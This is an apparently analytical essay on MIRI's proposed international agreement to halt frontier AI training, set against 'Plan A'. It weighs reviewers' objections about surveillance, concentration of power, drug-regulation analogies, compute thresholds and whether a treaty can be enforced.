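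Another practical objection from Plan A's supporter was that banning AI research would slow alignment research. Safety researchers learn a lot from experiments on capable models, and more capable models could help with the work. Defenders of the halt reply that researchers could ask the treaty body for more computing power when they needed it. That might work for a few large government projects, but it would be slow for the many small experiments that researchers usually rely on to decide what to study next.

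Since the reviews came out, the US government has temporarily banned a leading AI model. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026 that the government banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because it feared that people would use the model for hacking and terrorism, then lifted the ban after Anthropic promised more safeguards. So at least one government will act against a leading AI product when it sees a specific danger. But the ban was brief and covered one product, while MIRI wants governments to forbid a whole class of products for what could be decades. "Can't be implemented" is too strong as a claim about what governments are able to do, but it is probably right as a forecast for the next year or two.

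### Surveillance and concentrated power

Yudkowsky and Soares write that their measures would make little difference to most people's daily lives or to the power of the state. The reviewer in Reason calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". The reviewer thinks that having international bodies with military backing enforce the ban would put the world on a permanent wartime footing, and also warns that describing AI as certain to kill everyone makes people more willing to leave a powerful technology to governments and established companies.

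Harms has broadly libertarian views and does not want a global surveillance state either. Harms replied that governments already have to stop people from building nuclear weapons at home, and that they could track chips while leaving almost everyone's privacy almost entirely intact. This seems correct for the chips themselves, because a register lists machines, most of which belong to large companies, and current probes would keep users' data private.

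The other parts of the agreement are harder to reconcile with that promise. The research ban restricts what people study and publish, so governments would enforce it through interviews, informants and intelligence work. If governments had to control inference too, inspectors might need to know what ordinary customers ask AI models to do. The surveillance objection is therefore weak against the cap, fairly strong against the research ban, and strongest against any future controls on how people use existing models.

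Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule. They believe the present course is more dangerous, because advanced AI could help governments with mass surveillance, propaganda and repression. The comparison is fair if the agreement works, but if it fails after a few years, the governments that ran it could be left with both the monitoring system and an AI race.

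Reason's point about established companies is stronger than the replies acknowledge. Under the agreement, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could keep selling their existing models, while nobody could train a better one to compete. The big cloud companies could also earn money by hosting small owners' chips. All these companies would lose their most ambitious projects, so they would hardly welcome the plan, but it would protect their remaining business from new competitors. Negotiators could reduce this advantage by regulating the prices that declared facilities charge, which neither draft does.

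### How far the comparison with drug rules goes

The fullest defence of chip regulation against the charge of dystopia came from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. Alexander was defending Plan A, not MIRI's agreement, and the two differ most where MIRI is most controversial:

| | Plan A | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Factories and buyers register and accept inspections | Inspectors follow each chip to a declared facility |
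| Frontier training | Continues under a ceiling that rises gradually | Stops, with a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP |
| New algorithms | Companies must publish them | Governments ban the research |
| New open-weight models | Large companies stop training them after 2030 | Subject to the same training limits as other models |
| Switching chips off | Either the United States or China can do it | The council may be able to, by consensus |

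Alexander mainly compares the chip rules with those for addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall, whose makers and sellers must register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies must also show that their stock is secure and record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can read. These rules annoy patients and doctors, and there are occasional crippling shortages, but most people hardly notice the rules. Alexander expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. These figures are guesses, and a chip expert Alexander consulted put the starting point at the 20th percentile.

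The comparison with drug regulation fits MIRI's rules for tracking new chips well, since they require much the same of factories and large buyers. It also gives some support to rules for small owners, because drug regulation covers every local pharmacy. It fits the consolidation rule less well, because a pharmacy keeps its own stock, while a university lab with 24 chips would have to send them to someone else's building.

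The comparison with prescription drugs doesn't fit the ban on large training runs. A patient with a prescription can buy Xanax, so most of the demand is legal and the black market stays fairly small. Nobody could get permission for an ordinary training run above 10^24 FLOP. That makes the ban more like the one on cocaine, Alexander's example of a ban whose enforcement did harm of its own, through no-knock raids, street searches and drug cartels. MIRI's plan for finding small clusters already includes sting operations and monitoring of the black market. Far fewer people want to train a large AI model than want cocaine, so enforcement would not need to intrude nearly as much on ordinary life. But those few may include governments and very rich companies.

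Alexander also argues that regulators can leave phones and laptops alone. Someone would need 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world to train one frontier model, by Plan A's estimate. The largest successful training run spread over distant sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips. Both figures are less comforting under MIRI's much lower limits. If "frontier" means about 5 × 10^26 FLOP:

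0.1% × 5 × 10^26 = 5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is half of MIRI's Strict Threshold and fifty times its Monitored Threshold. A run at the Strict Threshold would need 1/500 as much computation as a frontier model. At the same efficiency and over the same time, it would take 0.01–0.02% of the world's phones and computers, which is still hundreds of thousands of machines. A private group would struggle to assemble that many in secret, but a government might manage it. MIRI's agreement has less room to ignore consumer hardware than Plan A, which can do so for years.

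Alexander's essay offers no support for the research ban. Plan A would make companies publish the research behind their models, so that many companies in several countries could build comparable ones. Its planners predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leading lab. MIRI wants to stop the same kind of research altogether. A government could not follow both plans on research, and Alexander's argument that regulation need not concentrate power depends largely on that research being open.

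Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power without those that spread it. The same could happen to MIRI's proposal. A government might adopt the register and the cap, which would let it see who owns the chips and keep them out of private hands, but exempt its own laboratories from the training ban. The drafts forbid such an exemption, but they protect against it only if both the United States and China join and keep checking on each other.

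Alexander's last argument is that people already accept a good deal of monitoring. Banks check who their customers are, and AI companies read some conversations. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the killer's account over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a chip register would be the start of surveillance. The argument doesn't help MIRI if its inspectors eventually have to monitor how people use AI, because they might need AI companies to keep consumers' conversations for longer, whereas Plan A would stop the companies from keeping them.

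### Is a treaty too weak for the danger?

The semi-outsider reviewer, whose background is in academic social science and national security, objected instead that a treaty is too weak a response if AI will kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. The reviewer compared their call for a treaty to warning that drug cartels were about to fight a war on your street and then asking the homeowners' association for a stern resolution. The review mentions the Kellogg-Briand Pact of the late 1920s, which banned war but failed to prevent it. It also faults the book for ignoring the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed after the Second World War. Under the plan, a United Nations commission would have supervised all nuclear projects, and the United States would then have destroyed its nuclear weapons. It failed, in circumstances that the reviewer considers much more favourable than today's.

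The Baruch Plan is a much better comparison for the November agreement than the Kellogg-Briand Pact. The pact had no inspectors and no means of enforcement, whereas most of the agreement's text is about how each side would check on the other. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because the plan would have removed its veto over punishments for violators. MIRI's draft avoids that problem by giving the United States and China a veto each, which makes the agreement easier to sign but also easier to obstruct.

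The review also leaves out the arms treaties that succeeded. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which MIRI uses as a model for factory inspections, eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet weapons and lasted until 2019, about as long as the halt MIRI has in mind. But both countries kept plenty of other nuclear weapons, so a violation would not have decided a war. If superintelligence is as powerful as MIRI believes, a country that cheated successfully might gain a permanent advantage or kill everyone, so countries would be more tempted to cheat, and more afraid of others cheating, than they were under the 1987 treaty.

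Ball worries that enforcement would be too violent. Yudkowsky and Soares want nuclear powers to threaten military strikes on countries that continue AI research, which Ball thinks would carry a huge risk of nuclear war. Ball doubts that the great powers would trust one another, and asks sarcastically whether China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. The reviewer for Transformer is less alarmed, noting that the threat of force implicitly backs all international agreements, but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares chose the most shocking way to say so.

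The chip rules partly answer Ball's objection. They do not require the great powers to trust one another, and they let governments have inspectors count chips before considering an air strike. Without a register of chips, a government that suspected a secret project would have to choose between ignoring it and attacking on intelligence that might be wrong. But the rules offer no solution if a nuclear power refuses to stop. In that case the danger Ball describes is real, and MIRI's only reply is that letting the project continue would be worse.

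When a reader asked for a better idea, the semi-outsider reviewer had none that seemed likely to work. The reviewer suggested a world government, or forcing everyone who knows how to build AI into a kind of monastery without technology and hunting down those who refused. The reviewer added that any workable plan would probably have to make AI development unprofitable.

MIRI's rules would do much to deter companies from secretly training better models. A company that did so could not sell the model openly, because customers would notice how good it was and inspectors would ask where it came from. Companies would also struggle to raise billions of dollars for a product they had to hide. Governments, however, might want such a model for military or intelligence purposes and would not need to sell it. The objection that a treaty is too weak is therefore much more serious for state projects than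 for private ones. How well the agreement could prevent state projects depends on how well the United States and China can monitor each other.
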